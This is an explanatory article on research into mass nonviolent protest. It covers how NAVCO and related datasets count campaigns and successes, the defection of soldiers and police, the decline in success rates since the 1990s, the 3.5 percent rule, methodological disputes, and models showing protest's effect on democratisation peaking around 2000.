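# The falling success of mass nonviolent protest and the part played by defection of soldiers and police

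## Protest campaigns, security forces and why obedience matters

Nonviolent resistance, also called civil resistance or people power, is a method of political struggle in which unarmed people use protests, strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate against an opponent, usually a government. Such movements helped to bring down the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan in 2019. Others failed, including one in Bahrain that the monarchy crushed in 2011. Over the past two decades, political scientists have listed hundreds of these movements, going back to 1900, and compared those that succeeded with those that failed. This work has produced the claims that mass nonviolent movements now succeed less often than they did in the 1990s and that they succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying orders.

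### What counts as a campaign, and as a success

Both claims depend on the researchers' choice to count campaigns. In 2008 *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, introduced the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes dataset (NAVCO), which much later work uses or extends. In the paper's sense, people wage a campaign when they keep up visible actions over time to reach a political goal. It may last days or years. Unlike a riot, it has leaders whom an outsider can identify, and often a name.

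"Nonviolent" describes people's actions, not their beliefs. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American scholar Gene Sharp (1990) counts nearly two hundred nonviolent methods, from vigils to parallel governments, and observes that most people who used them had no principled objection to violence but thought nonviolence was more likely to work. A campaign can also be classed as nonviolent even if some participants used violence. The NAVCO dataset's nonviolent category covers campaigns that were "primarily or entirely nonviolent", and Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that about 40 percent of them also had a violent flank, a fringe that might fight the police or attack counterprotesters.

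A maximalist goal is the removal of a national government, the end of a foreign occupation or colonial rule, or secession. The American civil rights movement, though large, is absent from the original NAVCO because it sought none of these. Chenoweth keeps to maximalist campaigns because they form a limited set for which figures are widely available. The boundary is a little loose, since *Selection from the NAVCO dataset v. 2.0*, which documents the 2013 release, also lists codes for policy change, institutional reform and greater autonomy. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, by Chenoweth and Kang, describes a sister project that explicitly includes reformist movements if they lasted more than a week and involved at least a thousand people.

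*Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* reports that NAVCO also has a minimum of a thousand participants, as does a rival list called NEVER, which nevertheless holds nearly three times as many nonviolent episodes. Many of the additional episodes are little-known protests that failed. The success rate is the number of campaigns that reached their goal divided by the number on the list, so a compiler who finds more obscure failures lowers the rate even if nothing in the world has changed. Stephan and Chenoweth worried that their own data might lean towards success, because would-be campaigns that governments crush in their infancy never reach the list.

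For a success, Stephan and Chenoweth required that the stated objective came about within two years of the campaign's end and that the campaign had a discernible effect on the outcome. A limited success won significant concessions short of the goal, such as local power-sharing or a change of dictator without an election. Everything else is a failure, including a campaign still running when the data stop. (West Papuans had resisted Indonesian rule since 1964; the 2006 entry for them is "failure".)

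Later work counts a campaign as a success only if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. Suppose a movement draws its largest crowds in March 2010, disperses that December, and sees the president resign under its influence in June 2012. The older rule makes it a success and the newer one does not. Chenoweth concedes that scholars contest the newer definition, but defends it as the most reliable for comparing cases. Both rules count only the victory, not what the winners did next. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, describes the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 as a victory won largely by nonviolent methods that quickly turned into centralised repression.

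### Why rulers need people who obey

The idea that connects these counts to soldiers, that rulers depend on obedience, is much older than the counts. Around 1552 a young Frenchman, Étienne de La Boétie, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how one man can hold down a million. He concluded that the man has only the strength the million give him. In the English translation, *Anti-Dictator*, he asks a tyrant's subjects where their master "acquired enough eyes to spy upon you", and enough arms to beat them, if not from them. His remedy sounds easy: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

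In the Discourse on Voluntary Servitude, Étienne de La Boétie argues that a tyrant's guards and halberds are mostly for show. He thinks a tyranny survives because many people profit from it. Five or six favourites serve the ruler, six hundred people profit under the six, six thousand under the six hundred, and so on down to millions who have some small stake in the arrangement.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that even a tyrant depends on the opinion of his own armed men. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he wrote, presumably because they far outnumber their rulers, so a government can rest only on people's opinion that it benefits them and has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". On Hume's account, a single tyrant's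 bodily strength reaches only a short way, so he can frighten the many only if some people already obey him for reasons beyond fear.

Sharp made a system out of this. He lists six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning people's acceptance of the ruler's right to command
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help
- skills and knowledge
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
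- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments that the ruler can inflict

A ruler's sources of power all come from the society he or she governs, and people there can withhold them. Activists know this argument through the term "pillars of support," which Sharp defined as "institutions and sections of the society that supply the existing regime" with its power. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict reprints that definition in *Pillars of Support* (2019), a training exercise. The center adds that rulers by themselves cannot "train the police and army, issue postage stamps or even milk a cow."

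Sharp thought that withdrawing obedience would work only if it was widespread and continued under punishment. It also usually needs organisations that can act independently of the state, such as unions, churches or villages, because a regime that has broken these up can deal with its subjects one at a time.

Martin calls this the consent theory of power and finds it too simple as a description of society. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both a superior and a subordinate, so people do not divide into rulers and subjects. Workers who want to withdraw their labour also need wages. Yet he prefers Sharp's theory to its more sophisticated rivals as a tool for activists, because activists can act on it.

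Martin discusses one objection that bears directly on soldiers. Koen Koch argued in 1984 that the modern state has absorbed so many sources of power into its own apparatus that losing popular support would hardly affect it. Martin replies that the ruler also needs the consent of the police, the army and other state employees, whom Koch leaves out. That is a good reply as long as people staff the apparatus. Martin faults Sharp for leaving technology out of the theory, though his own examples of technologies that help or harm resisters are telephones and television, not weapons.

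### The last pillar, and how it gives way

Sharp explains why soldiers and police hold a special place among the pillars. When workers strike and officials stop cooperating, a ruler who refuses to make significant concessions has to rely more on enforcement. This remains possible as long as one section of the population stays loyal enough to punish the rest. The ruler therefore uses sanctions to try to recover the other five sources of power. If the enforcers stop cooperating too, nobody is left to force the strikers back to work. In this sense the security forces are the last pillar, even if some of them waver on the first day.

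Defection is any withdrawal of obedience by security forces during a campaign. Nennstiel (2025), in *Interacting with Security Forces*, prefers the term "security force disobedience" for the whole family and treats defection as one member of it. Such acts may be covert or open, individual or collective. The main forms are these:

- Shirking: soldiers or police stay in post but do not carry out the order to repress. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators.
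- Public criticism: they speak against the government or renounce force on its behalf. Egypt's army announced in January 2011 that it would not use force against the protesters.
- Desertion: they leave. Conscripts in Iran slipped away from their units in the winter of 1978–79.
- Side-switching: they join the government's opponents. In Manila in February 1986 the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with President Ferdinand Marcos and backed the opposition.

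Some forms of defection are much easier to observe than others. A general who defects on television is obvious, but a policeman who arrives late and blocks the wrong street may be shirking or may be incompetent. The original NAVCO dataset records defection only as yes or no, and Stephan and Chenoweth coded "yes" only for "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders", excluding routine individual cases. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that measures that combine these forms have hidden important variation, and that this partly explains why the evidence on nonviolence and defection has been so mixed.

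A coup differs from defection in that officers or other insiders seize the government for themselves. Defectors stop serving the government, and someone else may end up running the country. The two are sometimes hard to separate. Enrile and Ramos appealed to the crowds in Manila only after Marcos had uncovered a coup plot among officers close to Enrile. In Sudan, generals removed Bashir after months of protest and then set up a military council. In such cases, whoever codes the outcome has to judge how much of it to attribute to the campaign and how much to the army.

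### From crowd to concession

The supposed causal chain begins with a large, socially mixed crowd. Its size alone disrupts daily life. Chenoweth argues that its social mix gives the movement ways to reach the groups the regime relies on. A conscript is more likely to recognise a neighbour or cousin in a crowd drawn from every part of his city than in a small sect. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that this leverage may shrink where the movement and its opponents differ in language, religion or culture. Sharp makes a similar point about foreign occupiers, who bring most of their enforcers from outside the country.

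When the government then orders troops to repress the protests, nonviolence is supposed to make them less likely to obey. Troops under attack tend to unite, while those facing unarmed people are in much less danger and can think more about the consequences they might later face for shooting. Changing sides is also safer, since armed insurgents may kill a soldier who surrenders to them. If some units do fire, the violence can weaken the government, as more people join the protests and the regime's own supporters and troops begin to doubt it. Sharp calls this process political jiu-jitsu, and others call it backfire.

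Sharp argues that sanctions work only on people who fear them. When some soldiers or police openly refuse to enforce orders, the government therefore loses more than those troops, because the threat behind every other order weakens. People who had stayed at home join the protests, and officials who had been loyal out of caution have less to fear from disobeying.

The ruler's exit can take several forms. Sharp thinks that opponents are seldom converted to the movement's view. Most often they accommodate, granting some of its demands because they think they can do no better. Widespread mutiny is part of a harsher mechanism, nonviolent coercion, in which the rulers still exist as a group but can no longer impose their will. In the extreme case, disintegration, no ruling group is left to surrender.

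Any of these links can fail. In Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad ordered military force against a nonviolent movement, enough of his forces obeyed, and a civil war followed. A campaign may also win in other ways. In South Africa, white business owners began to voice support for the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan, labour unions and professional associations withdrew their cooperation.

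Two complications are harder for outsiders to see. A ruler who expects troops to refuse may never order them to suppress a protest, so the prospect of defection helps the campaign even though no defection is recorded. A campaign's success may also cause defection. Soldiers who think a ruler is finished have every reason to abandon him, in which case their defection results from the campaign's success and did little to cause it.

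### Two claims and the question that joins them

The first empirical claim is that nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date the decline from 2001. The second claim is that defection drives success, which can mean that it raises a campaign's chances or, more strongly, that no campaign wins without it. Nennstiel rejects the stronger version because some campaigns have won without defection. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if both are true, it does not follow that campaigns lose more often because soldiers refuse orders less often. Chenoweth attributes most of the decline to changes in the movements themselves.

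What joins the two claims is a question about who does the enforcing. Automated enforcement means surveillance, arrest or force by machines, with few or no people in a position to refuse the order. The older arguments all have a human being at the point where such a machine would go: La Boétie's tyrant borrows his eyes and arms, and Hume's emperor has to persuade his guards. Sharp thought that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control became, the more human help it would require, which may not hold for cameras that need no one to watch the screens. The ruler would still depend on engineers, suppliers and power workers, but none of them would be standing in front of the crowd with an order to shoot. (Whether the machines themselves would obey any ruler who commanded them is a separate dispute.)

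If machines put down a campaign, a researcher would enter "no" in NAVCO's yes-or-no column on defection, just as they would for a campaign in which ten thousand soldiers received the order to suppress it, thought about it and obeyed.

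## Counts of campaigns and the fall in their success rate

Stephan and Chenoweth found most of their nonviolent campaigns by searching the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements. They checked these against encyclopedias, case studies and a bibliography of protest since 1945. According to *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of the 2011 book that grew out of their article, they then asked specialists whether each case was a major nonviolent conflict, whether the list lacked any notable ones, and whether it took proper account of failures.

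For violent campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan used existing lists of wars and insurgencies. The main one, the Correlates of War database, includes a conflict only if it caused at least a thousand battle deaths. An unarmed movement was counted only if someone had written about it. Both rules leave out campaigns that collapsed early. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this bias affects violent campaigns as much as nonviolent ones, so comparing them is still worthwhile, but their critics doubt this.

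The coders recorded each campaign as a single row, dated to the year in which participation peaked. A two-week rising therefore counts as much as a twenty-year struggle. The coders also had to judge whether a campaign had caused the result it sought. The Greek resistance, for example, does not count as a full success because the Nazis withdrew from Greece mainly as a result of the Allied victory. The newer one-year limit for success also dates from the book.

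### Rising until 2006, lower since

The first version of NAVCO covered 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, over a hundred of them nonviolent. Version 1.3 runs to 2019 and still has one row per campaign, which suits comparisons of outcomes over long periods. Version 2.1 has a row for each year of each campaign, so researchers can follow changes in a campaign's size or in the repression it met. It covers 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013, and in it Chenoweth and Shay added the Arab uprisings and corrected errors in its predecessor.

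For the longest series, Chenoweth combined version 1.3 with the Major Episodes of Contention data and counted 628 maximalist campaigns, 325 of them nonviolent.

| Campaigns | Nonviolent: succeeded | Violent: succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% | Stephan and Chenoweth |
| 1900–2019, ended campaigns only | 51% | 26% | Chenoweth |
| 1990s | as high as 65% | not given | Chenoweth |
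| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% | Chenoweth |

The two long-run averages are almost the same, so they don't show the recent fall in success. In 2011 Chenoweth and Stephan could still report that nonviolent campaigns were succeeding more and more often, because their data ended in 2006. Chenoweth counts 96 new nonviolent campaigns from 2010 to 2019, the most in any decade on record. The previous record was 60, set in the decade before. Fewer than 34 percent of the campaigns from 2010 to 2019 succeeded.

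Violent campaigns did even worse. Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones since 1900, and about four times as often since 2010. Nonviolent resistance has therefore become less effective while its lead over violence has grown, so evidence about the lead does not necessarily apply to the decline.

These figures, which end in 2019, seem to be the newest. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists a version 1.4 that runs to 2021 but gives no release date. Harvard's Ash Center, on its page for *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Tenth Session)*, says the latest version has 627 campaigns up to 2021 but does not say how many succeeded. The same page says the data exclude maximalist campaigns, evidently a slip for "include". The Major Episodes of Contention dataset, which Chenoweth and Kang introduced in May 2026, has 2,734 reformist and maximalist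 episodes from 1955 to 2018. It classifies outcomes and defection in much the same way as NAVCO, so researchers can now study whether protest for reform has also become less successful.

### How large a fall, and from where

With so few campaigns in a decade, some of the change in the success rate could be luck. Suppose the 1990s had 40 nonviolent campaigns, an invented but plausible number, since no decade before 2010 had more than 60. If outcomes were independent, a success rate of 65 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and a rate of 34 percent among 96 campaigns would have one of about 10. The resulting ranges, 50 to 80 percent and 24 to 44 percent, do not overlap. Uprisings come in waves, as in 1989 and 2011, so outcomes are not fully independent and the true margins are wider, but luck is still a poor explanation for a drop this large.

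The evidence for a decline is weaker when recent years are compared with decades other than the 1990s. Chenoweth reports that success rates stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010, but a decade with a 42 percent success rate would be statistically indistinguishable from one with a 34 percent rate. The 1990s were exceptionally good years for unarmed movements, and much of the decline is from that peak.

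A lower success rate also does not necessarily mean fewer victories. A third of 96 campaigns is 32 victories, though the number could be nearer 20 if Chenoweth's percentage covers only finished campaigns. In the previous decade, a rate just above 40 percent among 60 campaigns would give about 24. The number of victories may have hardly changed, while the number of campaigns rose by more than half. One would expect this if earlier victories had encouraged people to start campaigns with poorer prospects. The average would then fall even if no particular campaign's chances had changed.

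The success rates are also uncertain because between 24 and 39 nonviolent campaigns were still running at the end of 2019. Counting them as failures, as the original dataset did, makes the latest years look worse than they will later. Chenoweth's long-run percentages exclude them. The 8 percent figure for violent campaigns is probably more provisional than the nonviolent figure. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) describes a study by Ilker Kalin and colleagues which found that nonviolent movements tend to succeed sooner.

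### Defeated in nine cases out of ten?

Harvard's Ash Center, which houses the Nonviolent Action Lab where Chenoweth works, reports the lab's finding that about nine in ten mass movements for democracy since 2010 have ended in defeat. This is much bleaker than Chenoweth's 34 percent. The centre gives no dataset, number of cases or definition of defeat, so readers cannot check the figure. They can still work out which differences between the two figures could explain the gap.

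Counting partial victories more strictly is not enough. Limited successes make up 16 percent of the nonviolent campaigns that ended between 1900 and 2019. Even if the lab counted all of these and all unfinished campaigns as defeats, the share of defeats in the 2010s would be between two thirds and four fifths, depending on whether Chenoweth's 34 percent already includes the unfinished ones.

A later end date does not explain the gap either. With about 20 wins in the 2010s, the success rate could fall to 10 percent only if the total number of campaigns reached 200. For that to happen, more than a hundred further campaigns would all have to fail within a few years.

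The two figures most likely differ because they measure success against different goals. NAVCO's coders ask whether a campaign removed the government, while the lab may ask whether it brought democracy. Protesters in Sudan wanted Bashir removed, and he was, so the campaign succeeded by the first standard. A count of movements for democracy could reasonably record it as a failure, because a military council took over. The lab's category also leaves out campaigns for secession or against occupation, unless they demanded democracy as well. If this reading is right, the two figures are compatible, because a third of campaigns reach their immediate goal and far fewer produce a democracy that survives.

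### The 3.5 percent rule

The best-known number from this research is a threshold of 3.5 percent. In *The '3.5% rule'*, Robson (2019) wrote on the BBC's website that nonviolent protests involving that share of the population "have never failed to bring about change". The percentage refers to people who actively took part at the campaign's peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimates that between 2 and 4.8 million joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Donald Trump on 14 June 2025.

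Few movements have mobilised at least 3.5 percent of the population, but nearly all that did won. Chenoweth's rule describes those movements, and Chenoweth found that most successful movements never reached the threshold. People often reverse the rule. The Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth's employer, describes it as the observation that most successful movements have mobilised at least 3.5 percent. The rule does not apply to a campaign that stops at 1.3 percent, the average peak since 2010.

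The claim that no campaign had failed after passing the 3.5 percent threshold was also too strong. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth reported that the movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 had decisively failed after more than 6 percent of the population took part. Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency and not a law. An exception was always likely, because a perfect record in a small group proves little. If twenty campaigns passed the threshold and all of them won, the true risk of failure could still be as high as 14 percent, because even at that risk, twenty straight wins would happen about one time in twenty.

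It is unclear how much a huge crowd itself contributes to a movement's success. Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation, leadership and staying power probably matter as much as numbers and often come before them. In a passage reprinted by the Commons Library, a website for activists, Chenoweth describes the people in the streets as "the tip of the iceberg" of a movement's support. Cautious people may also join only when victory looks near, which would swell the crowds of winning movements in their last days. An organiser who brought out 3.5 percent of the population for a single afternoon would have the numbers but not necessarily the organisation and wider support that often lie behind them. Because the 3.5 percent rule comes from campaigns to bring down governments or end occupations, it may not apply to protests about a policy.

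### The dispute over the nonviolent advantage

Critics have said for years that NAVCO leaves out failed campaigns. In 2015, the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified thirteen missing Latin American cases. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version had omitted some cases, but said Lehoucq may have applied different criteria.

*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) tested how much such omissions could matter. Violence and victory both attract reporters and historians, so researchers are most likely to miss campaigns that are peaceful and unsuccessful.

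Dworschak first re-ran the eight statistical models behind the book's main claim and got the same numbers as the book. Each model estimates how much nonviolence changes the odds of success while holding some other factors fixed, such as the size of the country or how democratic its government is. In three of them, the effect of nonviolence was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the book marked it with the three asterisks that usually indicate a very secure result. According to a footnote in the book, the asterisks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

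Dworschak then concentrated on the fullest model that still showed an effect. In that model, nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, and a gap this large would appear roughly 7 percent of the time if nonviolence made no difference. The result is significant at the lenient 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. The model covers only 134 of the 323 campaigns because the rest lack data on at least one factor.

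The campaigns that had dropped out included 28 nonviolent failures. Dworschak filled the gaps in their data with plausible values fifty times, producing a pool of 1,400 slightly different cases. He drew one at random, added it to the 134, ran the model again, and repeated this 10,000 times. He then did the same with two to five added failures. In most runs with just one added failure, the result was no longer significant even at the 10 percent level.

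The result of Dworschak's simulation partly reflects how close the model already was to the threshold for statistical significance. The 134 campaigns include 50 nonviolent ones, of which 29 succeeded, and 84 violent ones, of which 23 did. One more failure would lower the nonviolent success rate from 58 to 57 percent. Lowering it to the violent rate of 27 percent would take about 56 more failures, which is more than the whole nonviolent sample. The simulation shows that the evidence for an effect was already thin after controlling for other factors, but it does not show that one missing protest explains the raw gap in success rates.

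Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolence works largely because it attracts more people, so a model that holds the number of participants fixed removes part of the effect it should measure. Dworschak acknowledges this, and when he left the number of participants out, the estimated advantage of nonviolence grew and was less sensitive to added failures. An unmeasured factor that affects both the choice of method and the outcome could still bias the estimate. For example, people might choose peaceful protest where they already sense that the government is weak.

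Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, concluding that the book misreported some results in ways that made the data look more favourable to civil resistance than they are, and that modest, reasonable changes to the models overturn others. They also reject the book's use of instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from coincidence. An instrument has to influence whether people choose violence or nonviolence without affecting the outcome in any other way. According to Dworschak, the book's instruments included the government's level of democracy and its material power. The objection looks right, because both could affect who wins by other routes, and the book's own main models treat them as possible influences on success.

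In April 2026, the date on Crabtree and Holbein's paper, Stephan and Chenoweth posted an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables, replacing a correction from 2019. In August they published a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Crabtree and Holbein say they have not shown that nonviolence backfires, and Dworschak thinks his results could at most point to no difference between the methods. On the raw counts, nonviolent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, but how much of that gap nonviolence itself causes is much less certain than the book made it appear.

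### Overlooked failures and the trend

Most of this dispute has no bearing on the decline, because the asterisks, the choice of models and the instruments concern the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Even if the critics are right on all these points, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns could still have fallen since the 1990s as Chenoweth reports.

Overlooked failures are the exception, since they can distort the trend as well. If researchers missed the same share of them in every decade, all the rates would be too high, but the decline would still be visible. They may, however, have missed a larger share in the past. Chenoweth notes that new information technology has made it easier to learn about events that would once have gone unreported. A failed protest in a provincial capital in 2015 would have left videos and online news reports, while one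 in 1993 may have left only a paragraph in a local newspaper. Counting recent failures more completely would lower the recent success rate relative to earlier ones and exaggerate the decline.

Omitted failures could explain the whole fall only if the true success rate in the 1990s was 34 percent instead of 65, which would mean that researchers missed about nine failures for every ten campaigns they listed. This is conceivable, since the rival list NEVER includes many obscure failures. But NEVER's extra cases would have to come mostly from the earlier decades, and better news coverage would, if anything, put more of them in the later ones.

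The growth of Chenoweth's list provides a rough check on whether the first version missed mostly failures. The list now has some 220 more nonviolent campaigns. At most 156 of these can have begun since 2000, so the compilers must have added at least fifty older ones. If the additions had been mostly failures, the success rate for the earlier years would have dropped noticeably. Yet Chenoweth's totals imply that about half or more of the nonviolent campaigns before 2010 succeeded, close to the original 53 percent. The check is not independent, because the same research group compiled both lists and may have missed the same kinds of protest twice. Dworschak recommends data from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political conditions. Its data now cover mass mobilisation back to 1900 but do not record how violent the mobilisation was.

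Armed campaigns have also succeeded less and less often since the 1970s. Better reporting cannot easily explain that decline, because a war that kills a thousand people was hard to overlook even in 1975. Some of the decline has causes specific to armed campaigns, such as the loss of Soviet and American sponsors after the Cold War. But if governments have become better at defeating challengers of every kind, changes in how protest movements organise can explain only part of the fall in their success rate.

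## Statistical tests of when mass protest worked, and why it stopped

A success rate covers only countries where people protested, so it cannot show how many of their governments would have fallen anyway. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) compares autocracies with and without mass campaigns from 1900 to 2019, and allows the estimated effect of protest to vary over time. Earlier counts record whether a campaign reached its own goal, but this study measures whether the country became a democracy soon afterwards.

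### Campaigns, countries and years

The protest data come from the Opposition Movements and Groups (OMG) dataset, which Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues introduced in *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (2025). It lists 1,452 movements between 1789 and 2019, with their goals, size, tactics, ideology and social make-up. It includes only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants in a year and aimed to change or defend the regime, remove the head of government or redraw the country's borders. According to PRIO's *Opposition Movements and Groups (OMG)* page, one version of the data also has a row for every year in which coders looked for a campaign and found none, so years with and without campaigns can be compared.

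Many of the movements in OMG oppose liberal democracy. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, in *The Pillars of Protest*, put them at 36 percent of the campaigns under way in 2014, excluding disputes over territory. The 2026 study includes only campaigns that called for democracy or for reforms such as open elections and limits on executive power. This rule probably excludes a few successes. For example, OMG's coders found no explicit call for democracy in Lithuania's independence campaign of 1990–91, although democracy followed. The main analysis includes violent campaigns because researchers disagree about which campaigns count as violent.

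Dahl and colleagues measured the outcome with V-Dem's expert-rated index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. A country below 0.4 counts as an autocracy, and a transition is a move from below 0.4 one year to above it the next. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but earlier research found that one near 0.4 agrees best with other lists of democracies. Egypt scored slightly above 0.2 under Hosni Mubarak and has scored about 0.1 since 2014. The uprising that removed him in 2011 counts as a failure by this measure, although it reached its immediate goal.

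Elections and new constitutions take time, so a campaign can affect the outcome while it is active and for two years afterwards. If people protested in 1986 and 1987, any transition up to the end of 1989 falls within that period.

### A model in which the effect can change

The model estimates the chance that a country that was an autocracy last year is a democracy this year:

Pr(Dₜ = 1 | Dₜ₋₁ = 0) = f(θMₜ + βxₜ)

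D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy. M is 1 if the country is within a campaign's window and 0 otherwise. The control variables are x, their weights are β, and f is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers want to know θ, the effect of a campaign. Suppose an autocracy without protest has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year. A campaign would raise that chance to about 5 percent if θ were 1 and would make no difference if θ were 0.

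The only controls are income per head, population, and the number of years the country has been an autocracy, because few other factors predict transitions reliably and even fewer have data back to 1900. With a single θ for all 120 years, Dahl and colleagues found a positive and statistically significant effect, as earlier studies had. The effect was somewhat larger for nonviolent campaigns, and violent campaigns on their own showed no link with democratisation.

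They then tested whether one fixed set of numbers can describe the whole period. The test uses the log-likelihood, a score that is higher the better the model predicts which countries democratised and when. If the relationships never changed, the score should build up at a steady rate as observations are added, so the first third of them should account for about a third of it. The test measures the departure from that steady rate:

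Bⱼ = √n × (λⱼ/n − (j/n) × a) / κ

Here λⱼ is the model's best possible score on the first j of n observations, a is the average score per observation in the full sample, and κ adjusts for ordinary random variation. If nothing has changed, B fluctuates around zero and has a 95 percent chance of staying between −1.358 and 1.358 throughout. B was outside those limits for much of the period from the 1940s onward, and furthest outside around 1989.

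This shows that something changed but doesn't identify what, since a general rise in the number of transitions could have the same result. A further check on the separate parts of the model found the clearest breaks in the baseline odds of a transition and in the effect of population, which fits poorly with the idea that protest itself had become more or less effective. Dahl and colleagues therefore let each part vary over time in turn and compared the fit using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Here the AIC is twice the log-likelihood minus two for every extra parameter, which penalises more complicated models. Scores closer to zero are better.

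| Part of the model allowed to change over time | AIC |
|---|---|
| None | −1037.4 |
| Baseline odds, by calendar year | −1032.4 |
| Effect of a campaign | −1020.0 |
| Effect of years under autocracy | −1033.7 |
| Effect of income per head | −1036.1 |
| Effect of population | −1032.8 |

Letting the campaign effect vary over time improves the score by 17.4 points, and no other change improves it by more than 5. Letting the other parts vary as well adds little. This test is better evidence than the first because it directly compares a change in the effect of protest with a general rise and fall in democratisation.

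### A peak just before 2000

In the final model, θ is a smooth curve over time, made of short pieces joined at chosen years. The researchers refitted the model on many random resamples of the data to estimate how uncertain the curve was.

For most of the twentieth century, the estimated effect of a campaign on democratisation is small and indistinguishable from zero. It becomes clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaks just before 2000, loses statistical significance by about 2014 and is close to zero in 2019. The estimate also spikes at the very start of the twentieth century, but that spike rests on very few cases and is no longer significant under a method that damps such swings.

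The lack of a detectable effect before the late 1970s does not rule out a modest one, because campaigns were less common then and the estimates are therefore imprecise. The data also end before campaigns from 2018 and 2019 had their full two years, so they omit any transitions those campaigns brought about in 2020 or 2021.

Since campaigns and transitions are both rare, a few famous cases might have produced the whole pattern. To check, Dahl and colleagues randomly chose successful campaigns from the peak years, recoded them as failures, and ran the model again. They had to recode more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened. They then recoded failures after 2010 as successes, and about 10 were enough to substantially weaken the decline. So the evidence for the peak is stronger than the evidence for the decline. Ten transitions is a lot for one decade, but a wave like that of 1989 could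 produce that many.

The pattern also held when the outcome was any rise of more than 0.1 on the democracy index, which includes improvements that stop short of democracy. It held in a sample of only nonviolent campaigns, and in the NAVCO data, though there the period when protest worked better starts somewhat earlier.

The peak could still be too high if failures from the 1980s and 1990s were overlooked. But unlike NAVCO's results, these do not depend on coders' judgement of whether a campaign caused the outcome.

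The model has to rely on timing, which can mislead if people protest when they sense that a government is already weak. Dahl and colleagues do not try to settle this, but say they see no reason why such a bias would be stronger in some periods than in others. That seems doubtful for 1989, because Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms both weakened communist parties across Eastern Europe and encouraged people there to protest. The model may therefore attribute some of the reforms' effect to the protests. The reforms' effect in Eastern Europe cannot fully explain the peak, which remains when Europe is left out, but rulers on other continents lost foreign support at about the same time.

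### Rulers who no longer fall

Dahl and colleagues repeated the analysis for two other outcomes: whether a ruler lost power for any reason, and whether anyone attempted a coup, successfully or not. The results divide the period since 1945 roughly as follows.

| Period | Ruler's removal | Coup attempt | Transition to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to early 1980s | More likely after protest | More likely | No detectable effect |
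| Early 1980s to mid-1990s | More likely | More likely, but the link is weakening | More likely |
| Mid-1990s to about 2010 | More likely | No detectable effect | More likely |
| Since about 2014 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Before the 1980s, protest helped bring down rulers, but another autocrat usually took over. In allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026), two of the researchers, Rudolfsen and Dahl, give the example of Ethiopia, where strikes and mass protests contributed to the fall of Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974 and a military dictatorship replaced him. They name Belarus, Iran and Togo as recent cases in which rulers outlasted large protests.

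Campaigns could remove a ruler or a colonial power without producing a democracy. This helps explain why Chenoweth's success rates were already above 40 percent in the 1960s, well before protest had any detectable effect on democratisation.

The recent decline consists of two changes. For democratisation, the 2010s look like a return to the conditions before 1980, and the three good decades in between, which the researchers call a "golden age", are the exception. The change in the removal of rulers is new, because protest had been associated with their removal through most of the twentieth century and that link disappeared around 2010. Since maximalist campaigns usually aim to remove a government, this second change is closer to what people mean when they say that protest has stopped working.

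The link between protest and coups faded earlier, probably for a different reason. After the Cold War, foreign governments punished coups more heavily, and armies may have become less willing to attempt them. By the mid-1990s protest no longer made a coup detectably more likely, yet its effect on democratisation was near its highest, so campaigns evidently did not need soldiers to seize power for them.

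### Smaller crowds, weaker organisation and social media

Chenoweth, who puts most of the blame on the movements, names four changes in them:

- Crowds became smaller. The average campaign involved 2 percent of the population at its peak in the 1980s, 2.7 percent in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010.
- Movements relied on street demonstrations and neglected general strikes and other methods that disrupt the economy more.
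- They organised through social media, which can fill a square at short notice but does not build organisations that can plan or negotiate. It also makes activists easier to watch.
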